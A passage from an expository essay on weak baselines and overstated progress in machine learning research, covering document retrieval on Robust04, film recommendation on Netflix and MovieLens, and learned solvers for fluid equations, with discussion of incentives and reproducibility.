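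Lin acknowledged that two papers chosen to make a point cannot show how common the fault is. For *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (2019), Yang, Lu and colleagues, including Lin, therefore looked for every paper from 2005 to 2018 with results on Robust04. They found 109 with usable scores, 18 of which used neural methods. The table gives their counts by type of method.

| | Non-neural papers (91) | Neural papers (18) |
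|---|---|---|
| Baseline below the median TREC entry | 28 (31%) | 8 (44%) |
| Best result below the median TREC entry | 21 (23%) | 4 (22%) |
| Best result below RM3 with default settings | 53 (58%) | 12 (67%) |

Scores again showed no upward trend. Only six papers beat the best entry of 2004, which scored 0.333. The highest score, 0.3686, came from Cormack and colleagues, who merged the rankings of several systems in 2009. Some of the low scores are not a fault, because not every paper was meant to raise accuracy. Researchers working on faster search, for example, may have had no reason to start from the best system.

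Lin singled out neural work because he expected a fashionable topic to attract more unreliable claims. The counts only slightly support this. Weak baselines were more common in neural papers (44%, against 31% for the others), but there were only 18 neural papers, so the difference could easily be chance. Weak baselines were also common in the 2009 survey, which covered years before neural ranking became popular, so haste and hype can at most have added to the problem.

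Yang and colleagues then used each of five neural networks to rerank the results of the tuned BM25 and RM3 combination. They scored each document as α times the network's score plus (1 − α) times the baseline's, with α chosen on separate queries.

| Ranking method | Average precision | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned BM25 with RM3 | 0.3033 | |
| with CDSSM | 0.2995 | −0.0038 |
| with DSSM | 0.3026 | −0.0007 |
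| with KNRM | 0.3036 | +0.0003 |
| with DUET | 0.3051 | +0.0018 |
| with DRMM | 0.3152 | +0.0119 |

Only DRMM made a statistically significant difference, and it did so under both ways of splitting the queries. The failure of the other four is weaker evidence than it looks, because their inventors had not tested them on Robust04, Yang's team relied on one toolkit's versions of them, and the collection has only 249 queries. DRMM relies mostly on exact word matches, while three of the others are designed to learn word meanings and DUET does some of both. Yang and colleagues suggest that 249 queries may be too few to learn meanings from.

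### Whether a gain survives on a stronger system

The original DRMM paper reported a rise from 0.255 to 0.279 over plain BM25, a gain of 0.024. When DRMM was added to the tuned baseline, it gained only 0.012. The method still helped, but half of its reported gain came from the weakness of the original baseline.

Experiments with more methods had mixed results. Armstrong's team switched common techniques such as word stemming and query expansion on and off within one search system, and found that the gains added up on average, though not in every case. Lin wrote that the team had dispelled the idea of additive gains, which overstates their result. Kharazmi and colleagues then tried newer techniques on 101 systems that other teams had entered in TREC, and found almost no additivity.

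Most of their tests concerned diversification, which reorders results so that they cover several meanings of an ambiguous query. The researchers sorted 71 of the systems by score into 19 weak, 42 medium and 10 strong ones, then applied nine variants of diversification to each. The three most successful variants had access to TREC's official list of meanings for each query, which no real search engine would have. They significantly improved 17 or 18 of the 19 weak systems, but only three, one and none of the 10 strong ones. The other six variants improved no strong system, and one of them made eight significantly worse. An ideal reordering of the same documents would have raised the strong systems' scores by about 24% on average, so they still had room to improve.

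Yang and colleagues mention a later 2017 study by Akcay and others that did find additive gains in diversification after better tuning. A new technique may therefore fail to improve a strong system because nobody has tuned it to that system.

Hal Daumé III, a language processing researcher, criticized reviewers' demand for strong baselines in a 2014 blog post, *The Myth of a Strong Baseline*. He doubted the assumption behind it, that a method which improves a strong system will improve a weaker one at least as much. His example was a neural model that had added about six BLEU points to a very strong translation system. Other groups added the model to their own systems and, as far as he had heard, gained one or two points. He argued that two systems can reach the same score with different faults, and that the model had repaired a fault that mattered more in the original system than in the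 others.

If a gain depends on which faults a system has, a method tested only on a weak system may still help a strong one, as DRMM did, so a weak baseline does not prove the method worthless. But the retrieval experiments mostly support the assumption that Daumé attacked. The two diversification variants that helped any strong system also helped 18 of the 19 weak ones, whereas success on weak systems was a poor predictor of success on strong ones. Someone who can run only one comparison therefore learns more from the strong baseline. Daumé would probably not object, since he also wrote that we learn nothing from beating a very crude system. His complaint was that reviewers treat the comparison as an end in itself, when an experiment should isolate the idea that the author claims is useful.

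### Why the warning of 2009 changed little

Ignorance of the problem is a poor explanation for weak baselines, at least in the later years. Lin noted that by October 2018 the 2009 paper had about 700 downloads and more than 130 citations, and whole workshops had discussed it. Yet Kharazmi and colleagues found that none of the baselines in seven SIGIR papers on diversification from 2010 to 2012 reached the level of their strong group.

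Armstrong and colleagues called the problem a broad failure of experimental method and noted that reviewers readily accepted weak results. They also built EvaluatIR, a public database of scores where anyone could check whether a claimed gain was a real advance. They warned that few new methods would look competitive there and that papers about the rest would risk rejection. According to Lin, the database never caught on.

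Lin gives the most direct account of incentives. He describes a collective action problem in which a researcher who alone adopts a higher standard publishes less for the same effort, so comparing against weak baselines is rational. What happened to EvaluatIR is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because researchers leave many free tools unused and Lin has no data on motives. He also suspects confirmation bias, but says he is not accusing anyone of misconduct. He points out that programs called BM25 differ in dozens of small, undocumented ways.

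The work of tuning baselines explains less of their neglect here than it did for the language models that Melis and colleagues retuned. Lin's grid search took some effort, but 60% of the papers on Robust04 scored below untuned RM3. Many of those papers came too early to use Lin's toolkit, which dates from 2017, but RM3 had been public since 2004 and the Terrier toolkit since 2005.

Kharazmi and colleagues put more weight on record-keeping. Speech recognition researchers had charted their best scores for years, while retrieval researchers paid little attention to the scores that TREC recorded. Music retrieval researchers did keep such charts, and when they saw that scores on some tasks had stopped improving, they moved on to other problems. Lin makes a similar comparison with language processing, where authors customarily copy the previous best paper's table and add a row. Those authors face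 the same pressure to publish, so if Lin is right, this habit can keep them from omitting strong earlier results despite that pressure. It does not ensure that the baselines are well tuned, though, since the undertuned LSTM appeared in such tables for years.

Daumé wrote that his field's obsession with new techniques made it unappealing to show that 90% of a gain came from new data and only 10% from the technique. Zobel returned to the subject in *The Limits of Batch Assessment of Retrieval Systems*, years after co-writing the 2009 paper, and blamed the pursuit of scores more than the choice of baseline. He invoked Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Yang and colleagues reported that the field had ignored the 2009 paper's warning but offered no view on why.

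Lin proposed that conference chairs ban weak baselines. One version of the rule would declare that "bag of words" models, which ignore word order, do not count as competitive. Yang and colleagues describe BM25 with RM3 as a bag-of-words method, so a literal reading of the rule would have excluded the baseline that cast doubt on the neural papers' gains. Lin also proposed that reviewers answer a specific question about the quality of the comparisons, which is harder to get wrong than a ban.

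### What pretrained models changed

The scepticism about neural ranking was out of date within a year. Lin recanted in *The neural hype, justified!*, published in the December 2019 issue of the journal that had carried his essay. The change came from models such as BERT, which learn from huge amounts of ordinary text before training on relevance judgments, so they did not have to learn the meanings of words from 249 queries.

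Yang and colleagues' paper already contained the first signs. It mentions CEDR, a ranker built on BERT that scored 0.5381 on a measure of the top 20 results, compared with 0.4514 for the tuned old baseline and 0.4718 when DRMM was added to that baseline. The set-ups differed, but a lead of nearly a fifth over the baseline is hard to attribute to tuning. The *document reranking* page on the leaderboard site Wizwand lists a later model, PARADE, with an average precision of 0.4084 on Robust04 using the longer description queries, well above the 2009 record. The *Overview of the TREC 2023 deep learning track* (2025) reports that pretrained models were still outperforming traditional methods in the track's last round.

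These results rule out one innocent explanation for the plateau, that human relevance judgments are too inconsistent for scores to go much higher. They also give some support to people who had defended neural ranking as exploration, an argument Lin had accepted in 2018 provided that authors admitted their models were not yet better. One version of CEDR even incorporated KNRM, which had added nothing to the tuned baseline. Still, the decisive advance was pretraining, which came from language processing. Retrieval researchers did not have to reform their baselines or reviewing to detect it because the gain, like that of the first neural language models, was big enough to show despite careless comparisons.

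Large language models may have been trained on the test material, a newer problem that a well-tuned baseline cannot solve. Staudinger, Kusa and Hanbury (2026), in *The LLM Effect on IR Benchmarks*, analysed 143 publications and found that systems using such models have scored about 20% higher on Robust04 since 2023. They also found signs that the models' training data included some of the test material. Leaving out the affected queries lowered the scores, but the results were still too uncertain to distinguish better methods from memorisation. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (2025) avoided the problem by writing queries newer than the models' training data, and reported that the rerankers had difficulty generalising to them.

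Published scores are now fairly trustworthy, though when a rerun differs greatly from the published score, it is usually worse. *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (2026) reran a range of retrieval methods and closely reproduced 76 of 109 published results. Of the other 33, 20 were at least three standard deviations worse than published, and only five were that much better. Selective publication could explain this imbalance, but so could small mistakes in the reruns, since some methods are sensitive to details as minor as capitalization. The full comparison used 297 results, 188 of which had no published score to check against.

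## Film recommendation: one method under two reward systems

Researchers in film recommendation worked on one method, matrix factorization, under two sets of rewards. In the Netflix Prize, a public contest that ran from 2006 to 2009, entrants were rewarded only for their score. On MovieLens 10M, a benchmark popular in the following decade, researchers were writing papers, and a paper needed a new method. Rendle and colleagues found that matrix factorization had become a strong baseline in the contest but a very weak one in the papers. This is about as close as the field comes to a natural experiment on incentives, although the two settings differed in other ways.

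### Predicting a rating

Matrix factorization starts from a table of ratings with a row for each user and a column for each film. Most cells are empty because each user has rated only a fraction of the films. From the known ratings, the program learns a list of numbers for each user and each film. To predict a missing rating, it multiplies the user's numbers by the film's, pair by pair, and adds the products to a starting estimate that allows for generous users and popular films. Suppose the starting estimate is 3.5 stars, the user's numbers are 1.0 and −0.5, and the film's are 0.8 and 0.4. The products are 0.8 and −0.2, so the prediction is 4.1 stars. Real models use lists of dozens or hundreds of numbers, and researchers call this length the dimension.

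One way to learn the numbers is gradient descent, which corrects them slightly after each known rating. It works well only if the researcher picks a suitable learning rate and a suitable penalty on large numbers. The Bayesian version draws many plausible sets of numbers and averages their predictions, which leaves fewer settings to get wrong.

Researchers score the predictions by root mean square error (RMSE), where lower is better. They square each error, average the squares and take the square root, so errors of 0.5, 0.5 and 1 star give an RMSE of about 0.71.

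### The MovieLens baseline

MovieLens 10M contains ten million ratings from a film website at the University of Minnesota. Researchers train on a random 90% of them and test on the rest. Over about five years, papers at leading conferences introduced eleven new methods that all scored better than any published result for matrix factorization. Rendle and colleagues then reran matrix factorization, along with some extensions from the Netflix contest.

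| Method | RMSE in earlier papers | RMSE when rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization, gradient descent | 0.8256 and 0.8030 | 0.7720 |
| Matrix factorization, Bayesian | 0.8197 | 0.7633 |
| Best new method (MRMA, 2017) | 0.7634 | |
| Bayesian, adding the date of each rating | | 0.7587 |
| Bayesian, adding which films each user rated | | 0.7563 |
| Bayesian, adding both | | 0.7523 |
| Bayesian, adding both and which users rated each film | | 0.7485 |

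In the published scores, MRMA led Bayesian matrix factorization by 0.0563. After the rerun, the two were level. The most elaborate extension of Bayesian matrix factorization beat MRMA by 0.0149, close to the 0.0181 that new methods had gained between 2013 and 2017.

The models in the last three rows of the table used the list of films that each user had rated in the test data, though not the ratings themselves. Netflix contestants had done the same, but a working recommender cannot know in advance which films somebody will choose to rate. Leaving the list out made the scores slightly worse. The version that adds only the date doesn't use the list and still beats MRMA by 0.0047.

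The rerun by Rendle and colleagues removes the evidence that the new methods were better. It doesn't prove that the old method is better because, as they concede, the new methods might also improve with more careful tuning.

### The same method in the Netflix Prize

Netflix offered $1 million to the first team to achieve an RMSE 10% lower than that of Netflix's own system. It released 100 million ratings, including a "probe" set for teams to check their work, and withheld the ratings in a "quiz" set, which it used for a public leaderboard. The table gives some of the scores that contestants and other researchers reported for matrix factorization without its later extensions.

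| Source of the result | Probe RMSE | Quiz RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Early version that filled in missing ratings | 0.94 | |
| Simon Funk, on his website | 0.93 | |
| Team Gravity | 0.9190 | |
| Team Pragmatic Theory | 0.9156 | 0.9088 |
| Team BigChaos | | 0.9028 |
| Team BellKor | | 0.8998 |
| Zhou and others | | 0.8985 |

The probe and quiz columns are not directly comparable. A model's quiz score is typically about 0.007 lower than its probe score, because a team can add the probe ratings to its training data before predicting the quiz ratings. Neither column can be compared with the MovieLens scores, because Netflix held back each user's latest ratings, which are harder to predict than a random sample.

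Even after allowing for the 0.007, the plain method improved by about 0.03, a large gain in a contest where the leading score fell by just under 0.01 between the 2007 and 2008 progress prizes. Rendle and colleagues attribute the contrast to the rewards. A contestant who improved matrix factorization moved up the leaderboard, but an author who improved it on MovieLens would have shrunk the lead of her own method and found the result hard to publish.

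### Why the usual checks missed the error

The MovieLens papers followed what most researchers would call good practice. Many reported standard deviations, and their gains were statistically significant, but neither can reveal that a baseline was poorly set up. One paper gave a standard deviation of 0.0004 for Bayesian matrix factorization, but the method's score in the rerun differed from the published one by 0.0564, about 140 times as much.

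Shared code did not help either, even though the data were public, the test procedure was simple, and several matrix factorization programs were freely available. Someone who reruns a badly configured program gets the same bad score and may take the agreement as confirmation.

Tuning should have exposed the weak baseline results. Rendle and colleagues suspect that researchers often search the wrong range of settings, though they do not identify what went wrong in the earlier papers. A shortage of computing power was probably not the cause, since Rendle and colleagues tried only eight combinations for gradient descent (four penalties and two learning rates), with values based on what had worked for Netflix contestants. A larger dimension explains little of the improvement, since the error was already down to 0.7756 at 64 dimensions and fell only to 0.7720 at 512.

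Comparing the results with earlier ones would have revealed signs of a problem with less work. The two published scores for gradient descent, 0.8256 and 0.8030, come from essentially the same method under two names, so the gap of 0.0226 should have looked suspicious. Bayesian fitting had also been the best way to learn a matrix factorization on the Netflix data, yet it appeared to be one of the worst on MovieLens.

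### What else differed between the two settings

The prize money is part of the incentive, so it fits Rendle and colleagues' explanation but makes it less precise. A million dollars might have drawn careful work under many rules, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of the prize's size from the effect of letting any method win.

The contest's public leaderboard probably mattered, since a team with a poor version of matrix factorization could see that other teams were doing better. Time doesn't explain the weak MovieLens baselines, because the MovieLens papers spanned about five years and the contest lasted only three. The hidden test set isn't a good explanation either, because it stops people from inflating their scores by fitting models to the answers, and the MovieLens baselines looked too bad, not too good.

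The number of participants is harder to dismiss. More than 5,000 teams submitted predictions to Netflix. Seven of the eleven new methods on MovieLens share two inventors, so the eleven came from only about five separate groups. If one group in fifty happens to set up matrix factorization well, the chance that at least one of five does so is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%, while with 5,000 groups it is nearly certain. The contest could therefore have produced an excellent baseline even if the average contestant was no more careful than the average author. In that case, the reward improved the baseline by attracting more contestants as well as by making each one work harder.

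Matrix factorization was also still fairly new when the contest began. Funk's 2006 version, which ignored the missing ratings instead of filling them in, was a breakthrough, and some of the work that followed was ordinary development of a promising idea. Not every contestant perfected the plain method. Pragmatic Theory, which belonged to the winning alliance of 2009, reported a quiz score of 0.9088 for it, worse than the 0.8985 that Zhou's group had published the year before. The winners combined hundreds of models, so they did not need each one to be the best of its kind.

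Lack of expertise is a serious rival explanation, because the scores improved when experts reran the methods. Koren was a member of the winning alliance and had invented two of the extensions in the MovieLens table, while Rendle had written the software for the rerun. But the settings that worked came from papers published in 2007 and 2008, which the researchers who reported the earlier MovieLens scores could have read. Unfamiliarity may have caused the bad scores, but the lack of any reward for correcting them better explains why they lasted for years.

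The contest is also evidence that SOTA chasing doesn't always lead to neglected baselines. Netflix contestants did little except chase a score, and in doing so they strengthened the baseline and found extensions that still worked on other data a decade later. Chasing a record seems to weaken baselines mainly when researchers have to set the record with a new method. It still has other drawbacks, such as winning systems made of hundreds of parts.

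### Neural recommenders against their neighbours

Researchers have since moved away from predicting star ratings. In most current work, a program recommends a short list of items, and researchers check whether the list includes items the user later chose. For *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach searched four leading conferences from 2015 to 2018 for papers on neural networks designed for this task. They found 18, of which only seven came with code and data that let them reproduce the results with reasonable effort.

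They then compared the seven methods with much simpler ones. The best known is the nearest-neighbour method, which recommends items similar to those a user already likes, or items liked by similar users. They tried 35 combinations of settings for each simple method. For the neural networks, they kept the published settings, which was fair because the inventors had chosen them for the same data.

Simple methods often beat six of the seven networks. The seventh, Mult-VAE, was 10% to 20% more accurate than the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned SLIM, a linear model from 2011. Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues extended the work in *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019) and found that conceptually simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible networks.

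The results for neural collaborative filtering, one of the most widely used of the networks, show that the word "often" matters. The table gives its hit rate, the share of test cases in which the program ranked the target item in its top ten.

| Method | Pinterest | MovieLens 1M |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular items | 27.4% | 45.3% |
| Nearest neighbours, by item | 87.4% | 66.0% |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 87.2% | 71.2% |
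| SLIM (linear model) | not tested | 71.6% |

On Pinterest, the network performed as well as a nearest-neighbour method. On MovieLens 1M, it clearly outperformed the simple methods, and only SLIM matched it. Another network, CVAE, performed best on some datasets when the list had 100 or more items, though few users would scroll that far.

One comparison also had a problem with its test data. SpectralCF, a neural network, beat the best simple method by 50% on the training and test split of MovieLens 1M that its inventors had shared. The test portion contained far more ratings of popular films than a random split would produce. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues split the data at random, as the original paper had described, the network's top 20 included 18.4% of the relevant films, while a list of the most popular films, the same for everyone, included 18.5%. The inventors did not explain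 the difference.

Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues blame neglected baselines on the search for the "best" model and higher accuracy. Rendle and colleagues blame the low reward for work on known methods. Both are opinions, but the Netflix Prize fits the second better, because contestants who pursued only accuracy improved the old method.

### A reward for checking

The rewards in this field have since changed in one respect, and a researcher can now earn some standing by tuning an old method. In 2020 the field's main conference, RecSys, opened a track for papers that reproduce earlier work. Said and Bellogín (2026) report in *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* that the track grew from two papers in its first year to 22 in 2025. The track's most cited paper, in which Rendle and others defended matrix factorization against neural collaborative filtering, had 365 citations by early 2026, three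 times as many as any other paper in the track.

Old methods did improve once this was possible. *Diffusion Recommender Models and the Illusion of Progress* (Benigni, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach, 2025) describes two examples, both from the track. In 2022 Rendle and others retuned iALS, a matrix factorization method from 2008, and found it competitive with much newer models. In 2024 another team did the same for BPR, a method from 2009. These examples are weak evidence that the lack of reward had been holding the old methods back, because the early reruns that revealed the problem came before the track and may have inspired both the track and the later work.

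Researchers who propose new methods have changed much less. *Everyone's a Winner! On Hyperparameter Tuning of Recommendation Models* (Shehzad and Jannach, 2023) examined 21 papers from 2022 and found only two that fully documented how every method was tuned. None of the shared code included the baselines. Poor documentation doesn't prove poor tuning, and Shehzad and Jannach admit to the same fault in their own earlier papers.

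To measure how much neglecting to tune a baseline could matter, they also ran seven neural recommenders on three datasets, once with tuned settings and once with settings picked arbitrarily from the usual ranges. On every dataset, the worst tuned model beat the best untuned one. On MovieLens 1M, for example, the worst tuned model scored 0.100 on a measure of ranking quality, the best untuned one 0.071 and the best tuned one 0.300. An author could therefore have tuned only the worst of the seven methods and reported that it beat the other six. Arbitrary settings are an extreme case, but a program's default values may not be much better.

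Weak baselines were still appearing in 2025. Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025), in *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, examined networks that try to infer what a user wants at the moment. They found 13 recent papers in leading outlets and could run the code from five. In each case, at least one older method was more accurate. However, one of the networks recommended about twice as large a share of the available films as the best older method did.

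Four of the five original papers had given every model the same small dimension, in one case explicitly "for a fair comparison". This can severely weaken a baseline, even though every model is treated the same. Benigni and colleagues note that iALS does very well with a dimension in the thousands, while papers commonly fix it at 64 or 128.

Lack of computing power does little to explain such choices. On the largest dataset that Shehzad and colleagues timed, one of the networks took about 33 hours to train, while an item-based nearest-neighbour method took under two and a half minutes. At that speed, a researcher could try 50 settings of the older method in about two hours.

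Diffusion models, which many image generators use, came to recommendation more recently. Benigni and colleagues tested four from the SIGIR conferences of 2023 and 2024. For each one, they found at least one older method that matched or beat it. Benigni and Ferrari Dacrema (2026) published an extended version under the same title, covering nine methods. Only 25% of the reported results were fully reproducible, and tuned older methods consistently beat the scores in the original papers. One model's accuracy varied by up to 18% between runs, and the original papers for the first four models gave no estimate of variation. Repeated runs would have exposed this problem immediately, although they had been no protection on MovieLens.

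Benigni and colleagues add that a weak baseline can leave the new method poorly tuned, since an author whose method already beats the baseline has little reason to keep tuning it. A diffusion model that loses to a tuned baseline may therefore do better with more tuning. They argue that its inventors should have to demonstrate this, because retuning every new method would take too many resources for the people who check it.

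Older methods remain competitive with recommenders built on language models. *Token-level Collaborative Alignment for LLM-based Generative Recommendation*, a paper from January 2026, reports that SASRec, a neural model from 2018, beat every such generative system in its tests except the one the paper introduces. In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026), matrix factorization was again the most accurate baseline for predicting ratings, in both the original results and the rerun.

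Incentives may explain why weak baselines persist, because the new track rewards people who check methods but doesn't change the rewards for people who invent them. Habit may also contribute, since one of the five intent-aware papers took most of its baseline scores and its fixed dimension from another.

Most of the recent evidence comes from a small circle of researchers around Jannach and Ferrari Dacrema, who have an incentive to find that old methods win, since that makes a more striking paper than finding that they lose. They do share their code and acknowledge contrary results. Shehzad and colleagues cite a study by Anelli and others in which complex graph-based networks outperform extensively tuned older methods on some datasets, and they point out that companies have used complex recommenders successfully for years.

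## Deep learning in the sciences: how common weak baselines are

Rerunning a few well-known methods can expose a weak baseline, but it can't show how often researchers in a field use one. Two studies of deep learning in the sciences come closer to measuring this. In one, two physicists graded 76 papers on the equations of fluid flow. In the other, mentioned earlier, Ellington and colleagues had a language model write baselines for tasks from 36 papers in leading journals.

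### Seventy-six claims to beat a standard solver

Partial differential equations describe how quantities such as pressure and temperature vary across space and time. Most of the ones engineers need have no exact solution, so a standard solver divides space into a grid and time into short steps, then calculates the value in each cell at each step. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. A learned solver is usually a neural network that trains on a standard solver's output and then predicts solutions directly. Its main attraction is speed, so the standard solver is the natural baseline.

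In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, the plasma physicists McGreivy and Hakim (2024) tried to find every paper that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed, or some proxy for speed, with a standard solver's. They searched the publications of 258 researchers and the papers that cite two key works, and by April 2023 had found 82 that qualified. Of these, 76 reported beating the standard solver, four reported doing worse, and two had similar or mixed results.

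They then checked the main claim of each of the 76 winners against two rules. The first is to compare the solvers at equal accuracy or equal running time. The second is to compare with an efficient numerical method, since the best method for an equation can be orders of magnitude faster than a poor one. When unsure, they usually passed the paper. The table counts the grades they published.

| Comparison with the standard solver | Papers |
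|---|---|
| Unequal accuracy only | 35 |
| Inefficient standard method only | 19 |
| Both faults | 6 |
| Unclear | 2 |
| Fair | 14 |

The baseline was weak in 60 of the 76 papers (79%). The papers with fair baselines reported smaller speed-ups, none above about five times, while some of the others claimed ten thousand times or more.

McGreivy and Hakim graded the papers themselves, and they already held a strong view. In 2022 they had submitted a conference abstract titled *In Computational Physics, Machine Learning Research is a Speculative Bubble*. To catch their own mistakes, they wrote to each paper's authors and received 15 replies covering 23 papers. Seven replies agreed with the grades, six disagreed and two supplied more information, and McGreivy and Hakim changed six entries as a result. This is some reassurance, though they heard nothing about roughly 70% of the papers.

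The share is similar in at least one unrelated field. McGreivy's doctoral thesis, *Differentiable Programming for Computational Plasma Physics* (2024), cites a review of machine learning for predicting mental wellbeing in which 30 of 39 papers (77%) made meaningless comparisons with weak baselines. Yang and colleagues found a lower share, 44%, among neural papers on document retrieval, but they counted a baseline as weak only if it scored below the median entry in an old contest, which is a much easier standard for a baseline to meet.

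### A solver that is faster than itself

Suppose a standard solver takes 64 seconds to simulate a flow on a 256 by 256 grid, with an error of 0.1%. A 64 by 64 grid has one-sixteenth as many cells, and its larger cells usually allow proportionally longer time steps, so the solver needs only a quarter as many steps. The run then takes one second, but the error rises to 3%. Comparing the two runs by time alone would show a 64-fold speedup, even though the solver is the same and the error is 30 times larger.

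Suppose a learned solver takes half a second and also has an error of 3%. An author who compares it with the 64-second run will report a 128-fold speed-up. At equal accuracy, the learned solver is only twice as fast. The remaining factor of 64 comes from accepting a less accurate answer, which speeds up the standard solver by the same amount.

The most cited paper in the review used a weak baseline. It introduced the Fourier neural operator, a network that predicted a two-dimensional flow in 0.005 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for a standard solver on a 256 by 256 grid. McGreivy and Hakim found that another standard method could match the network's accuracy on a grid of only 7 by 7 cells, with several numbers stored for each cell. The network was only seven times faster than this method, and it ran on a graphics processor while the standard method ran on a laptop CPU.

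They repeated ten of the published comparisons in this way, using stronger baselines. The table shows five of them.

| Learned solver | Original claim | Against the stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier neural operator | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| DeepONet | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Physics-informed DeepONet | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Google's learned fluid solver | 80 times faster | slightly slower |
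| Learned one-dimensional solver | needs 4 to 8 times fewer unknowns | needs 2 to 4 times fewer |

In seven of the ten cases, the stronger baseline beat the learned solver. This rate can't be generalized to the whole field, because McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited papers on one- and two-dimensional problems with simple shapes, for which very fast standard methods exist. Google's researchers had independently reached the same conclusion about their solver by comparing a similar one with a stronger baseline. Their paper on that comparison is one of only four in the review that report losing to a standard method.

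### Missing defeats

The new method won 76 of 82 published comparisons, so some losses have probably gone unpublished. McGreivy and Hakim also read 232 abstracts from the wider field that mentioned results. They found that 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative ones. Researchers in every field use abstracts to present their work favorably, but the share mentioning only positive results is still unusually high here.

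For a more direct test, McGreivy and Hakim turned to physics-informed neural networks (PINNs), which they had left out of their main review. A PINN learns to satisfy the equation itself, and people who work on PINNs know that it usually needs hours or days to reach an accuracy that a standard solver reaches in minutes or less. Of 60 papers that used PINNs on fluid equations, only five (8%) compared the method's efficiency with a standard solver's in the abstract, compared with 61 (80%) of the 76 papers in the main review that claimed to outperform a standard solver.

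The contrast exaggerates the bias because a paper could enter the winning group only if it compared speeds somewhere, while the PINN papers had no such requirement. Of the seven PINN papers that compared efficiency anywhere in the text, five (71%) did so in the abstract, which is close to the winners' 80%. The other 53 contained no such comparison, which is better evidence of the bias, although some authors may have left it out because every reader already knew the answer.

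In *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, an essay about his years as a doctoral student, McGreivy describes trying PINNs on simple equations from plasma physics. On the slightly harder ones, no amount of tuning gave a decent solution. A friend at another university had failed too. McGreivy presented his results only as a poster at an obscure conference, and he says it took four years for anyone to publish a paper on how PINNs fail.

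### Which cause explains which fault

McGreivy and Hakim blame inefficient baselines largely on a lack of expertise. Machine learning researchers often don't know the numerical methods for a given equation. Numerical analysts could help by publishing more benchmarks, but they tend to study the theory of their methods. Even specialists find it hard to predict which method will be fastest on a particular problem. This plausibly explains most of the 25 papers with an inefficient baseline, but it can't explain three whose authors had tested a stronger baseline and reported the comparison with a weaker one in the abstract.

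A lack of expertise does not explain comparisons at unequal accuracy well. Researchers usually already have the standard solver, because it produced their training data, and they only have to rerun it on a coarser grid to match the accuracy. McGreivy and Hakim attribute this fault mainly to the many choices researchers make during a project, combined with a preference for positive results. They found the fault in 41 of the 60 comparisons they graded as weak, so avoiding most of the problem required little knowledge of numerical analysis.

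The 41 teams may have used weak baselines for reasons other than wanting to report a better result. Machine learning researchers are used to treating the solver's output as the correct answer, so they may never think to make it less accurate on purpose. Others may have copied the comparison from the Fourier neural operator paper, which had 941 citations by July 2023.

McGreivy and Hakim attribute the preference to both good intentions and perverse incentives. Researchers in this area look for ways machine learning could help science, so they take less interest in the ways it doesn't. Machine learning research also rewards new ideas and positive results, and academic careers and well-paid industry jobs depend on the belief that the technique will be useful. In his essay, McGreivy admits that he moved into the field in 2018 mainly for the salaries, job prospects and prestige. He calls the core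 issue a conflict of interest, because the people who evaluate the models benefit from the evaluations. His admission explains why he entered the field, but it doesn't show that such motives influenced anyone's choice of baselines.

This incentive differs from the one in film recommendation, where the inventor of a recommender needs her own method to beat an older one. A physicist who has retrained in machine learning also needs the whole approach to look worthwhile. The colleagues who review her paper may need the same, and if so, they have little reason to ask for a baseline that would make the approach look bad.

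To address missing expertise, McGreivy and Hakim advise authors to consult numerical specialists and justify their choice of baseline. To change the incentives, they want journals and conferences to offer registered reports, in which reviewers accept a study before anyone knows the results. They also want reviewers to reject papers for unfair comparisons, but not because a new method performs worse than the baseline in a fair one.

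### Replies and later comparisons

Most of the published reactions McGreivy collected accepted the finding. Lorena Barba, an engineering professor who had complained of "questionable baselines" in a 2023 talk, *Anti Patterns of Scientific Machine Learning to Fool the Masses*, called the review solid evidence for her concerns. Stephan Hoyer, who leads a team at Google Research, described the review as a good summary of why he had moved on to weather and climate.

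In *Envisioning better benchmarks for machine learning PDE solvers*, Brandstetter (2024), who had helped invent one of the seven solvers that lost, agreed that fair comparison is difficult and called for stronger benchmark problems. He also argued that learned solvers might do better on complex industrial problems than on the simple ones in the review. He co-founded a company that sells simulations of such problems, so he has a financial interest in this argument, but later work gives it some support.

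Zhang, Marwah and colleagues (2026), in *Breakeven complexity*, calculated how many simulations a user must run for a learned solver to save as much time as it took to prepare. If preparation takes *B* seconds, and one simulation takes *s* seconds with the standard solver at equal accuracy and *t* seconds with the learned one, the number is *B* / (*s* − *t*). McGreivy and Hakim had recommended an equivalent formula, but Zhang's team knew of nobody who had used it.

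In the earlier example, suppose that generating the data and training the network took 100,000 seconds. At equal accuracy, the learned solver saves half a second per run, so it takes 200,000 runs to make up that time. An author who compares it with the 64-second run instead will calculate a saving of 63.5 seconds per run and report that about 1,600 runs are enough.

Zhang and colleagues found that learned solvers can need hundreds of thousands of runs to break even on simple two-dimensional test problems. The number fell consistently as the problems became harder, such as when they had more dimensions or more turbulent flow. The ten replications may therefore have tested learned solvers on problems where these solvers were least likely to be useful.

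Huang and Stuart (2026), in *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, compared learned solvers with well-matched standard methods for flow through porous ground, two-dimensional fluid flow, and air pressure on vehicles. The comparison ignored training costs, which favours the learned solver. In all three cases, the learned solver was substantially faster at low or moderate accuracy, and the standard method was better at high accuracy. *Numerical PDE solvers outperform neural PDE solvers* (2025) is less favourable to learned solvers. It found that standard methods did better on the class of equations it studied, and adds that researchers had compared learned solvers extensively with one another but not carefully with standard methods. Learned solvers appear to have a real advantage in some settings, but weak baselines had made it look much larger and more general.

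### Baselines written by a language model

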